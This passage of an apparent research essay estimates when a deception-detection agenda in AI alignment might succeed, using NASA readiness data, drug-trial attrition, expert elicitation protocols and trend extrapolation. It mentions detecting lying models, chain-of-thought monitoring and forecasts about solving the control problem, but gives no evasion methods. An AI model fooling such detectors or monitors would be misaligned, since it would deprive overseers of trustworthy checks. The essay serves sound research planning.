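One such setback can add years to an estimate. Suppose a new model sets Agenda A's detector back from level 6 to level 4, and repeating the two steps takes as long as it did the first time. Adding that time to each of the 12 NASA histories raises the median time to level 8 from nine years to almost 12, and lowers the share that finish within ten years from 67% to 33%.

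### The difficulty of what remains

A readiness level records what people have already demonstrated. A technology at level 2 may have only routine work ahead of it, while one at level 6 may face a problem that nobody knows how to solve. According to GAO's guide, an assessment can identify specific risks, such as missing performance data, but measuring those risks takes a separate analysis.

Engineers have made other scales to fill this gap. John Mankins, who wrote NASA's definitions of the nine levels, proposed a scale of research and development difficulty in 1998. James Bilbro later developed another, called advancement degree of difficulty. Alexander reproduces a version of Mankins's scale with a probability of success at each step:

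| Expected difficulty of meeting the research objectives | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Very low | 99% |
| Moderate | 90% |
| High | 80% |
| Very high | 50% |
| So high that it needs a fundamental breakthrough | 20% |

The probabilities are part of the definitions, so they don't measure how often projects at each step succeeded. Alexander hoped to use the scale to predict cost and duration, but too few of the NASA records included a difficulty rating. The scale is still useful because it makes assessors state how difficult they expect the work to be. Two people who both put Agenda A at level 3 may discover that one expects hard engineering while the other thinks the field needs a new idea about what belief means in a model.

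The last two rows seem the most plausible for Agenda A. The slower NASA technologies gave a 50% chance of finishing within ten years. Multiplying that by the chance that the agenda succeeds at all gives 25% if the difficulty is very high and 10% if the agenda needs a breakthrough. The milestone plan's 28% chance of reaching every milestone falls between the success chances for those two ratings, and multiplying it by the same 50% gives 14%.

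These figures don't need another correction for overruns, because the NASA times are actual durations and already include them. They also assume that the detector never drops back a level, which is optimistic if developers keep releasing new kinds of model throughout the decade.

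## Allowing for agendas that fail

The NASA records leave out abandoned technologies, so a forecaster needs data from another field to estimate how often agendas fail. Drug development has some of the best records of failure. A company tests a drug's safety in Phase 1 and its effect on one condition in Phase 2. In Phase 3, the company repeats the test on more people and against other treatments, and then a regulator decides whether to approve the drug. After each phase, the company either pays for the next one or stops.

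### How often drugs fail

Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) followed 41,040 company-sponsored programmes between 2000 and 2015, each testing one drug against one condition. They report in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* that 13.8% of programmes entering Phase 1 led to an approved drug. The American trade body BIO (2021) put the figure at 7.9% for 2011 to 2020, from 9,704 programmes according to CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*. BIO's previous report put it at 9.6% for 2006 to 2015, from 7,455 programmes, according to *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*.

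| Estimate | Chance of approval from Phase 1 |
|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, all conditions | 13.8% |
| The same data, older counting method | 6.9% |
| The same data, each drug's lead condition only | 21.6% |
| The same data, cancer | 3.4% |
| The same data, vaccines for infectious disease | 33.4% |
| BIO, 2006–2015 | 9.6% |
| BIO, 2011–2020 | 7.9% |

Missing records explain much of the gap between the methods. If a drug has records for Phases 1 and 3 but none for Phase 2, Wong and colleagues assume that it passed Phase 2. The older method counts only recorded transitions, so it leaves out many successes. The mix of diseases also affects the overall rate, which is 20.9% without cancer, a disease that made up 42% of the programmes. Estimates differ even for a single type of product, such as vaccines. Pharmacy Times' *Oncology drugs have lower approval success rates than other conditions*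 summarises a report that gives vaccines a 16.1% chance, about half of Wong and colleagues' figure, and BIO's latest report gives 9.7%.

As with milestones, the chance that one candidate succeeds is the product of its chances of passing each gate. BIO's phase success rates for 2006 to 2015 were 63.2%, 30.7% and 49.6%, which multiply to 9.6%.

Wong and colleagues' Phase 2 rate looks like a copying error. They print 58.3%, which is also their figure for infectious disease, but the nine disease groups in the same table average 48.6% when weighted by size. Multiplying 48.6% by their rates for Phase 1 (66.4%) and Phase 3 (59.0%) gives 19.0%, still well above the reported 13.8%.

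The remaining gap comes from unfinished programmes. The 13.8% is approvals divided by programmes with a known outcome, so it leaves out nearly 9,000 programmes that were still in Phase 2 or 3. Each of those had passed at least one gate, while the programmes that failed early are all counted. A new programme's chance is therefore closer to 19%, if the gates are as hard to pass as they used to be. A success rate for research agendas would also be too low if it covered only finished ones, because failures tend to finish first.

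The odds of success also depend on the starting point. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* cites an industry estimate that one or two of every 10,000 substances made in laboratories become medicines. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* found that 20% of 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries led to human trials. Of the 83 drug therapies it classified that had been tested in people, it counted three as clear successes and four as successes with caveats. Agenda A hasn't yet passed an agreed laboratory test, so it is more like these early projects than like a drug entering Phase 1.

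For a candidate that succeeds, the forecaster adds up the durations of the phases. Median trial lengths were 1.6, 2.9 and 3.8 years for the three phases, which add up to 8.3 years. BIO's average from Phase 1 to approval is longer, at 10.5 years, probably in part because it includes the regulator's review and the gaps between trials. Cancer drugs spent a median of 13.1 years in trials, compared with 5.9 to 7.2 years for other diseases.

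### One agenda

Suppose an agenda like A has to work in the laboratory, then work on realistic models, then pass an outside test. For illustration, let the chances of success at these three stages be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and let the stages take two, three and three years.

| Result of one attempt | Chance | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at the first gate | 50% | 2 years |
| Fails at the second gate | 35% | 5 years |
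| Fails at the third gate | 6% | 8 years |
| Succeeds | 9% | 8 years |

The chance of success is $0.5\times0.3\times0.6$, or 9%. This is lower than the milestone plan's 28%, which came from judgments about Agenda A's own steps, whereas attrition rates describe a typical member of a class. That plan also averages eight years, so with the same spread, the chance of finishing within ten is again 84%. Agenda A therefore has an 8% chance of success by the end of 2036.

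### Ten agendas

A funder may care only whether some agenda succeeds. If ten independent agendas each have a 9% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.09)^{10}=0.61.$$

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose all ten need the same agreed transcripts to pass the second gate, so that either all of them can pass it or none can. There is a 30% chance that the gate opens, and if it does, each agenda has a $0.5\times0.6$, or 30%, chance of passing the other two. The chance of at least one success is now

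$$0.3\times(1-0.7^{10})=0.29.$$

Each agenda still has a 9% chance of success, and the expected number of successes is still 0.9. But the successes are now positively correlated, so the chance of getting none is higher.

More generally, let $q$ be the chance of an obstacle that would defeat every agenda, $p$ each agenda's overall chance of success and $m$ the number of agendas. Then

$$P(\text{at least one})=(1-q)\left[1-\left(1-\frac{p}{1-q}\right)^m\right].$$

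Dividing $p$ by $1-q$ is necessary because the 9% already allows for the obstacle.

| Chance of a shared obstacle | Ten agendas | Twenty agendas |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 85% |
| 25% | 54% | 69% |
| 50% | 43% | 49% |
| 70% | 29% | 30% |

In the bottom row, ten more agendas of the same type add less than one percentage point. Adding one agenda that has the same 9% chance but doesn't need the transcripts would raise the total from 29% to 36%. Funders who want at least one success should therefore ask what each new proposal has in common with the ones they already support.

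Shared causes affect drug development too. Wong and colleagues found that success rates in different disease groups rose and fell together over time, and they attribute this to some systemic factor. In alignment, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists an agenda whose researchers worry that future AI may run on a different computational basis from today's. If so, probes and similar tools would not transfer to it, which would set back Agenda A and most other work on models' internals at the same time.

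Fast progress in AI can also be a shared cause of failure. AISafety.com began in 2021 as a startup meant to contribute to alignment. In *Retrospective*, its founder attributes its failure to rapid advances in language models and the usual difficulties of startups.

### Waiting for one success, the first success or the next one

A single agenda with a 9% chance has no median time to success, and the eight years apply only if it succeeds.

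The first success in a field can come a little sooner. If ten independent agendas start together and a successful one is equally likely to take any time from four to twelve years, a successful agenda takes eight years on average. In the 61% of cases where at least one succeeds, the first success takes 7.4 years on average. The difference is small because, in those cases, usually only one of the ten succeeds.

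When a field starts new projects every year, the time between successes can be much shorter than the time each project takes. If ten agendas like these began each year, the field would eventually average 0.9 successes a year, or one every 13 months, though each still took eight years. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* reports that the US regulator approved 46 new drugs that year, or one every eight days, and no one would mistake that interval for the time it takes to develop a drug. Overestimating how long projects take is an easier mistake to make with a young field, since a pipeline that started five years ago may have produced nothing yet simply because its first projects are still running.

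If a field can run only one attempt at a time and starts again after each failure, the table implies that an attempt lasts $0.5\times2+0.35\times5+0.15\times8$, or 3.95 years on average. One success takes about eleven attempts on average, so the expected wait is $3.95/0.09$, or 44 years. The median wait is 32 years. With fixed durations, restarting raises the chance of success by the end of 2036 only from 9% to 13.5%, because a second attempt can't succeed by then unless the first fails at its first gate.

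Spotting failures sooner would shorten the wait. Phase 2 trials of drugs that companies then dropped ended 8.1 months earlier than those of drugs that advanced. Spotting failures at the second gate that much sooner would cut the expected wait here from 44 years to 41. Combining gates could also shorten it. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* compares a typical 6.7 years for separate Phase 2 and 3 trials with 37 months for a combined trial on a platform that several drugs share. If one three-year test replaced the last two gates, with the same overall chance of passing, the expected wait would fall to 39 years. But when several agendas share a test, a flaw in it can distort the results for all of them.

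All these waits are based on the assumption that later attempts are as likely to succeed as the first. Researchers may learn from failure, but repeated failure can also be a sign that the problem is hard, as in Wu's model.

### Counting alignment agendas

*Need for NAMs* collects 60 estimates of drug attrition from 25 publications, covering periods between 1963 and 2017. Alignment doesn't seem to have a single comparable estimate. The equivalent data would be a list of every agenda that began in a given year, with its success criterion and whether it met that criterion, got a negative result, ran out of money, merged with another agenda or is still going.

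Incomplete records are a problem even in medicine. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs in Japan* looked at 261 American trials that began between 2007 and 2017. Regulators had approved 10.3% of the drugs and companies had withdrawn 2.7%. The other 87% were still in development or their status was unknown.

Statistical methods can allow for unfinished projects by estimating the chance of passing each stage from the projects that have reached it. *Factors Affecting Combination Trial Success (FACTS)* did this for 113 drug combinations. Only two, or under 2%, had won approval, but an estimated 12.4% eventually would. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0% to 25.5%, so even a hundred or so projects may give only a rough estimate.

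Alignment's nearest equivalent is the yearly Shallow review. The 2025 edition covers about 70 agendas. It lists three organisations that were active but published nothing that year, and its "Graveyard" of inactive work has two entries, which suggests that roughly 3% of agendas close each year. At that rate, 86% should survive five years. Yet Gavin, who compiled the 2023 edition, wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the previous five years, unless one defines them very broadly.

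Comparing editions gives a different rate. The table traces 17 entries from the 2023 edition to the 2025 edition by name and description. The entries come from three parts of the list and are not a random sample.

| Entries in 2023 | Same name in 2025 | Under another heading | No entry of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 on interpretability and how models learn | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 on preventing deception | 0 | 3 | 0 |
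| 6 on the theory of agents | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 8 |

If the last column meant that work had ended, the closure rate would be 27% a year, and only a fifth of agendas would last five years. That rate is closer to Gavin's impression, but it overcounts closures. Two of the eight missing entries, the interpretability work at EleutherAI and the startup Leap, were still in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). They disappeared the year the compilers reorganised the list by type of solution instead of by prominent people and groups. Most of the missing theory entries had one to four people each, so they are weak evidence about an agenda with 300.

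A change of name can also hide that an agenda continued. "Externalised reasoning oversight" in 2023 is recognisable as "chain of thought monitoring" in 2025, and "eliciting model anomalies" became "model psychopathology". The reviews list agendas active in a given year, so they over-represent long-lived ones and miss those that began and ended between editions. A reader also pointed out that three research outputs in the 2025 text have titles that don't exist.

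When it was unclear whether a clinical trial had ended, Wong and colleagues counted it as terminated if nothing had been reported for 360 days in Phase 1, 540 in Phase 2 or 900 in Phase 3. In alignment, this rule would count some active agendas as terminated. The research group ARC Theory had published nothing in 2023 when Gavin listed it, but the 2025 edition of the list includes five outputs from its work on heuristic explanations.

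### Does the comparison with drugs hold?

A drug trial has a measured endpoint, and a regulator outside the company gives the final verdict. Few alignment agendas have either, so their outcomes can be hard to score. For example, OpenAI's Superalignment team failed to reach its goal, and Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) treats the plan as abandoned. But weak-to-strong generalisation, the team's idea of using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, still had an entry in the 2025 review and had not been judged a success or a failure.

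Data on closures also measures only how long agendas last, not their chance of success, though it does limit how often agendas that need many years can succeed. At a closure rate of 27% a year, an agenda has an 8% chance of lasting eight years, and at 3% it has a 78% chance. Even the 3% rate would lower a schedule's chance of success within ten years from 84% to about 66%.

A number borrowed from medicine may look more scientific than it is, and a funder who sees 9% may close an agenda that deserved more time, which is a good reason to give a range. If the 9% for Agenda A could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, its chance of success by the end of 2036 is between 3% and 23%. But leaving failure out sets the chance of eventual success at 100%. If the true chance were 9%, that would be wrong by 91 percentage points, while an estimate three times too high would be wrong by 18.

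## Asking experts in a structured way

The 9% chance of success in the last section is for a typical project in its class, so it would stay at 9% even if Agenda A's probes were twice as good. People who know the agenda can take such details into account, but if a forecaster simply asks them as a group, their answers tend to follow whoever speaks first or is most senior. In structured elicitation, the forecaster asks several people the same precise question, collects their answers separately and combines them by a rule chosen in advance.

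### A procedure for Agenda A

1. Choose perhaps twelve people: four who work on the agenda, four alignment researchers who work on something else, and four with good forecasting records and no stake in alignment.
2. Write down the success criterion, the growth in staff and the other baseline conditions, and let the panel query the wording before anyone answers.
3. Train the panel on practice questions that already have answers, and show each person how often the truth fell outside the range they gave.
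4. Ask each person privately for the chance of success by the end of 2028, 2031 and 2036, for the chance that the agenda never succeeds, and for written reasons.
5. Circulate the answers and reasons without names, then discuss where they differ.
6. Ask everyone again in private. Nobody has to change their answer.
7. Combine the second set of answers, and publish the individual ones next to the result.

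Wording the questions usually takes the most work. One person who received *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a set of poll questions for people interested in AI safety, replied that the questions were too vague to give probabilities for. To them, "post-AGI" could describe the present or something that would never come. *Competition*, a LessWrong post that invited forecasts about AGI researchers' opinions, shows how much detail a good question needs. It asks how many years it will take until at least half of the top researchers know the main safety concerns and agree that nobody should build superintelligent AGI before solving them. The person who would judge the answers listed the ideas a researcher must understand to count as aware, and those he would leave out because safety researchers hadn't yet agreed that they matter.

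The panel can also answer the same question under different assumptions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by MIT researchers in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Assuming cost-effective countermeasures, they put only five above 10%. A funder of Agenda A would learn more from two answers, one assuming 20% growth and one assuming none, than from either alone.

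Questions about events with a common cause need to be conditional on each other. A comment under *AI risk microdynamics survey* points out that a convincing test for misaligned AGI would probably require much better transparency tools, which would also bring researchers closer to aligning it. Questions about the detector and the agreed transcripts in Agenda A's milestone plan need to be conditional for the same reason.

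### Four protocols

Several established protocols cover most of these steps. They differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other and who decides the final estimate.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | Source of the final figure |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written feedback over several rounds | A rule, often the median |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private estimates | A rule, such as the mean or median |
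| Sheffield | A meeting with a facilitator | The group, by agreement |
| Cooke's classical model | None needed | An average weighted by performance on test questions |

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction as the core principles of Delphi. The MIT study used three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but people can't question one another as quickly as in a conversation.

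*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA method (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) to estimate the numbers in models of AI risk. Each expert studies the model and gives a first estimate with reasons, the group discusses the disagreements, and everyone then estimates again. To reduce overconfidence, experts first give the lowest and highest plausible values, then their best guess, and then the chance that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest. People who start with their best guess tend to stay too close to it.

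In the Sheffield method, each expert's judgments become a probability distribution. A facilitator then helps the group agree on the distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the whole discussion. This produces a single distribution with reasons to support it, but a forceful member has more influence than in Delphi.

All group methods can lose information. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) criticises Delphi and similar methods for losing the conditions attached to experts' views and for defining consensus inconsistently. An expert may give Agenda A a 20% chance because they would give it 40% with agreed transcripts and zero without them. If the final report contains only the 20%, the funder won't learn how much the estimate depends on the transcripts.

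Some researchers now replace the human panel with language models, which is cheap. *Scalable Delphi* cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's ratings but had a positive bias. As with automated research, agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence.

### Does it help to weight the better experts?

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, experts give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. If the answer falls outside an expert's range on four of ten seed questions, that expert gets a low calibration score, because a well-calibrated person would do that badly only about 1% of the time. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a score that rewards narrow ranges, and experts below a cut-off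 get no weight.

Abigail Colson and Cooke compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 33 studies conducted between 2006 and 2015. Performance weighting did better in 32 of them when scored on the same seed questions used to set the weights, which is an easy test. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the results on the rest, performance weighting still did better in 26 studies. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, which made its answers about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but they were somewhat less well calibrated.

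Agenda A's organisers could take seed questions from unpublished experiments, such as how many lies a particular probe caught on a new model. But experts who are good at guessing next month's result may not be good at guessing whether a ten-year effort will succeed. The weights should therefore not be treated as settled, and it would be sensible to publish the unweighted answer too and see how far the two differ.

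### Combining five answers

Suppose five experts give Agenda A chances of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of succeeding by the end of 2036. The median is 20% and the mean is 29%. To find the geometric mean of odds, we first convert each probability $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$, which gives 0.053, 0.11, 0.25, 0.67 and 2.33. The fifth root of their product is 0.296, which converts back to a probability of $0.296/1.296$, or 23%.

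The three rules react differently to an extreme answer:

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70% | 20% | 29% | 23% |
| The same, with 95% in place of 70% | 20% | 34% | 31% |
| The same, with 0.1% in place of 5% | 20% | 28% | 12% |

The median of the experts' estimates is the safest choice if someone may have misread the question or wants to sway the result, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses it for the first round. But the median also ignores an unusual estimate from someone who is well informed.

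The mean of the experts' probabilities is right if one of them has the correct picture of the problem and each is equally likely to be that person. The mean chances of success by 2036, success later and no success ever will also add up to 100%, while the medians may not.

The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence better than the mean does, because it gives the same pooled chance whether the experts update before or after pooling. Suppose a new result is twice as likely if the agenda will succeed by 2036 as if it won't. Every expert's odds double, so the pooled odds double too, and the pooled chance rises from 23% to 37%. With the mean, updating first gives 40% and pooling first gives 45%. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to answers close to 0% or 100%, and a single answer of 0% makes the pooled chance zero.

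When experts have each seen different evidence, the pooled answer should be more extreme than any of these averages, because independent reasons for doubt add up. Agenda A's experts have mostly read the same papers, so that adjustment would be hard to justify. They probably disagree about whether anyone can solve the labelling problem, which is a reason to use the mean. If their answers differ mostly because it is hard to put a number on a vague feeling, one of the other rules is better. The choice of rule changes the estimate by nine percentage points, much less than the 65-point gap between the experts.

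A single pooled figure can hide wide disagreement among experts. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey on whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30%.

### How wording moves the answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey of 2,778 AI researchers that produced the 69-year gap between the forecast dates for machines that outperform humans at every task (2047) and the full automation of labour (2116). An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, so neither forecast required firms to deploy the machines.

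Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents answered others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption.

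Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports the results of the next edition, published in September 2026. The date for all tasks had moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098, a gap of 56 years. The researchers gave these answers in December 2024, almost two years before the results were published. Only 10% of the people invited responded, and the survey team thinks the sample under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

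The form of the question also affects the answer. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. The first group gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 34 years, and the second group within 17 years. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally. Agenda A's panel could answer in both forms and then reconcile the answers, though a panelist who thinks the agenda will probably never succeed can't name a year by which success is 50% likely.

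Pooling the answers can also exclude the view that an agenda may never succeed. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers, then averaged the resulting curves. A gamma distribution's cumulative probability always approaches 100%, so it implies that success will come eventually. For an agenda that may be impossible, the forecaster should separately estimate the probability that it never succeeds, and use the curve only to describe the timing if it does succeed.

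### Asking what the panel will say

Another wording problem arose in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to track what experts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and the public expect from AI. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose a scenario of "rapid" AI progress as the closest to reality. But LEAP's first report described the average expert's answer, 23%, as the chance that the world in 2030 would be closest to that scenario.

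These questions can have very different answers, as titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, showed with a similar example. Suppose you think rapid progress has a 23% chance. You expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share you expect is $0.23\times90+0.77\times20$, or 36%. Your best answer differs from your 23% belief under either of two scoring rules. It is 36% if the organisers score you on squared error, as LEAP does, and 20% if they score you on absolute error.

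Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, now also says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction describes the question accurately, but readers still can't tell from it which question each respondent had in mind.

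The researchers asked the question this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panelists' votes and score the forecasts. titotal accepts this but would also ask for the direct probability, because a forecast about the panel mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objects that the "slow" scenario already includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030, so respondents may have taken fairly fast progress as the minimum.

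LEAP still uses its panel to judge whether AGI exists. In the spring of 2026, it asked for the chance that more than half of its panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance and, if the panel does agree by then, a median year of 2050. That year is easy to misquote because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Experts also gave a 75% chance of agreement by 2065 if it happens at all, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s.

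For Agenda A, the outside testers' verdict replaces the panel's vote. The verdict is more reliable because the testers have to follow a stated procedure, but the panel should still estimate how likely a mistaken pass is.

### What people have asked about alignment

Metaculus has a question on whether anyone will solve the control problem before "weak" AGI. According to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an essay from a contest on the site, a solution could be alignment or another approach, such as constraining what an AI can do. A solution that came after AGI but before superintelligence would count as a "no". The forecast was 10% in April 2022. By November 2025 at the latest, it had fallen to a median of 1% among 212 forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*. The mean was 4.5%, so pooling the forecasts by mean instead of median gives an answer more than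 four times as high.

The fall from 10% to 1% may mostly reflect earlier expected dates for AGI rather than lost confidence in safety research. In April 2022, forecasters on the site expected the first AGI, defined by four tests, in 2037. In October 2026, the Metaculus median for a "weakly general" system was September 2027. A 10% chance over 15 years is about 0.7% a year, which gives 1.4% over two years and 7% over ten. The 1% therefore shouldn't be used in an estimate for 2036 without adjustment. It also covers a much bigger problem than Agenda A's.

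*Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (will_aldred, 2024) had a forecast of 11% in November 2025, with 44 forecasters. Philosophical competence is a different problem from alignment, so the 11% can't be used as a forecast about alignment. The question also belongs to a series that, unless otherwise stated, assumes AGI doesn't cause human extinction (Metaculus, *Five Years After AGI*, 2024). That assumption excludes the futures in which an alignment failure would be most obvious. The 1% forecast on NMorrison's question about OpenAI's Superalignment goal is about an announcement by one company.

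In one survey, alignment researchers rated the statement that current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before AGI, and their most common answer was "somewhat disagree". This result helps gauge how optimistic they are, but a forecaster can't turn it into a probability, because the researchers may have had different solutions and different dates for AGI in mind.

*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by Open Philanthropy, goes down to the level of single agendas:

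- **Interpretability.** Will anyone correctly predict that a large AI will misbehave using only interpretability methods, by 2025, 2030 or 2050?
- **Eliciting latent knowledge**, which means getting an AI to report what it believes. What is the chance of a proposal that the people who posed the problem think is over 90% likely to work, by 2024, 2028, 2032 or 2034?
- **Debate.** What is the chance that an AI trained through debates with human judges gets a perfect score on a set of questions about truthfulness, by various dates from 2026 to 2038?

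The list also includes questions about how much each extra $10 million of research would raise some of these chances, which is close to what a funder needs to know. It gives no answers. The success criteria vary in quality. A perfect score is easy to check, but an AI could get one without showing that debate works on questions too hard for the judges. The criterion for latent knowledge is closer to the real goal but depends on the opinion of a few people. Agenda A's outside test is meant to avoid both problems, but it is hard to carry out.

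### How accurate have experts been on AI?

At the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress over the following year in a survey by AI Digest. They weren't a typical expert panel. Most came through social media and a newsletter, half expected machines that could do every task by 2030, and most of those with AI experience had five years of it or less. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results:

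| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
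| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The panelists predicted benchmark results well but were less accurate about the effects of AI outside the laboratory. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a panel's accuracy over one year may be a poor guide to who is right about the next ten.

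LEAP's experts did worse on a programming benchmark. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" AI progress and mentions similar errors on three older benchmarks. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems. With so few problems, chance could explain part of the result, but probably not a five-year error.

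The experts were cautious again in spring 2026. They were asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, and the median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. The Erdős problems that AI solved in 2026 suggest that this estimate was much too long.

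These errors all concern AI capabilities, and there seems to be no comparable record of forecasts about alignment research, so they are a weak reason to raise every expert's estimate for Agenda A. The panel could start such a record by predicting results that will arrive soon. For example, each expert could give a range for the share of deceptive runs on the *AgentDecept* test that the best published probe will catch by the end of 2027, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Comparing the forecasts with the results would show whether the panel is too hopeful or too gloomy about this kind of work, and the questions would also serve as seed questions for Cooke's weights.

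### People who judge their own agenda

The people who know most about an agenda usually work on it, and they may be too hopeful. Their funding depends on its prospects, and the planning fallacy leads people to underestimate how long their own work will take. Selection would bias their estimates even without these pressures. Suppose the five experts who gave Agenda A between 5% and 70% formed their opinions before choosing a job, and the two most hopeful joined it. The staff would average 55% and the three outsiders 12%. A survey of staff would give almost twice the average of the whole group, even if everyone answered honestly and nobody had changed their mind.

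Surveys of AI researchers show gaps of this kind. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than people at the leading companies. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

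A gap alone doesn't show which side is wrong. Anthropic's staff see models before the public does, and experts have often underestimated AI progress, so the staff may be closer to the truth. Outsiders can be biased too, like the observers in Buehler and colleagues' experiment, who were too pessimistic.

The forecaster can ask insiders mainly for facts, such as which experiments failed and how long the labelling has taken, and then ask the whole panel for the overall probability after they have read those facts. Publishing separate averages for insiders and outsiders lets a funder see how much the estimate depends on which group they believe.

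Asking the staff of two agendas to rate both can also measure the bias. If Agenda A's staff give their own agenda 55% and a rival 15%, while the rival's staff do the reverse, each group favours its own work by 40 points. Using only the ratings from the other side would give both agendas 15%. That may be too low, because the groups compete for the same money and so have a reason to mark each other down. This is partly why the four forecasters with no stake in alignment are on the panel, although they will need the most help to understand the labelling problem.

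## Extrapolating measured progress

If researchers have already measured an agenda's progress several times, a forecaster can extrapolate the trend without asking anyone for an opinion about the date:

1. Choose a metric that researchers have measured in the same way several times, and that has to improve for the agenda to succeed.
2. Choose the value that would count as success.
3. Plot the measurements and fit a curve. Costs and error rates often fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale.
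4. Solve for the date when the curve reaches the success value.
5. Put a range around that date, and make it wider the further away the date is.

If an error rate is now $r$, halves every $h$ years and has to fall to $r^*$, the time needed is

$$T=h\log_2\frac{r}{r^*}.$$

Agenda A's criterion has two error rates, so the forecaster has to hold one constant and track the other. Suppose researchers set the detector to catch 99% of deceptive transcripts and then measure how often it flags honest ones. If that false-alarm rate is 10% today and halves every 12 months, it will reach the required 0.1% in 6.6 years.

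| Assumption | Time to success |
|---|---|
| Halves every 9 months | 5.0 years |
| Halves every 12 months | 6.6 years |
| Halves every 18 months | 10.0 years |
| Halves every 12 months, but success requires 0.01% | 10.0 years |
| Levels off above 0.1% | Never |

The forecaster could instead hold false alarms at 0.1% and track the share of lies the detector misses. Suppose it misses 10% today. That rate only has to fall to 1%, which takes 3.3 years if it also halves every 12 months. But the two series must reach their targets on the same day, because the criterion is a single pair of error rates. They can't both keep halving every year, so at least one trend has to change. Fitting both metrics takes little work and can show that a forecast is less reliable than it looks.

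### How fast the error grows

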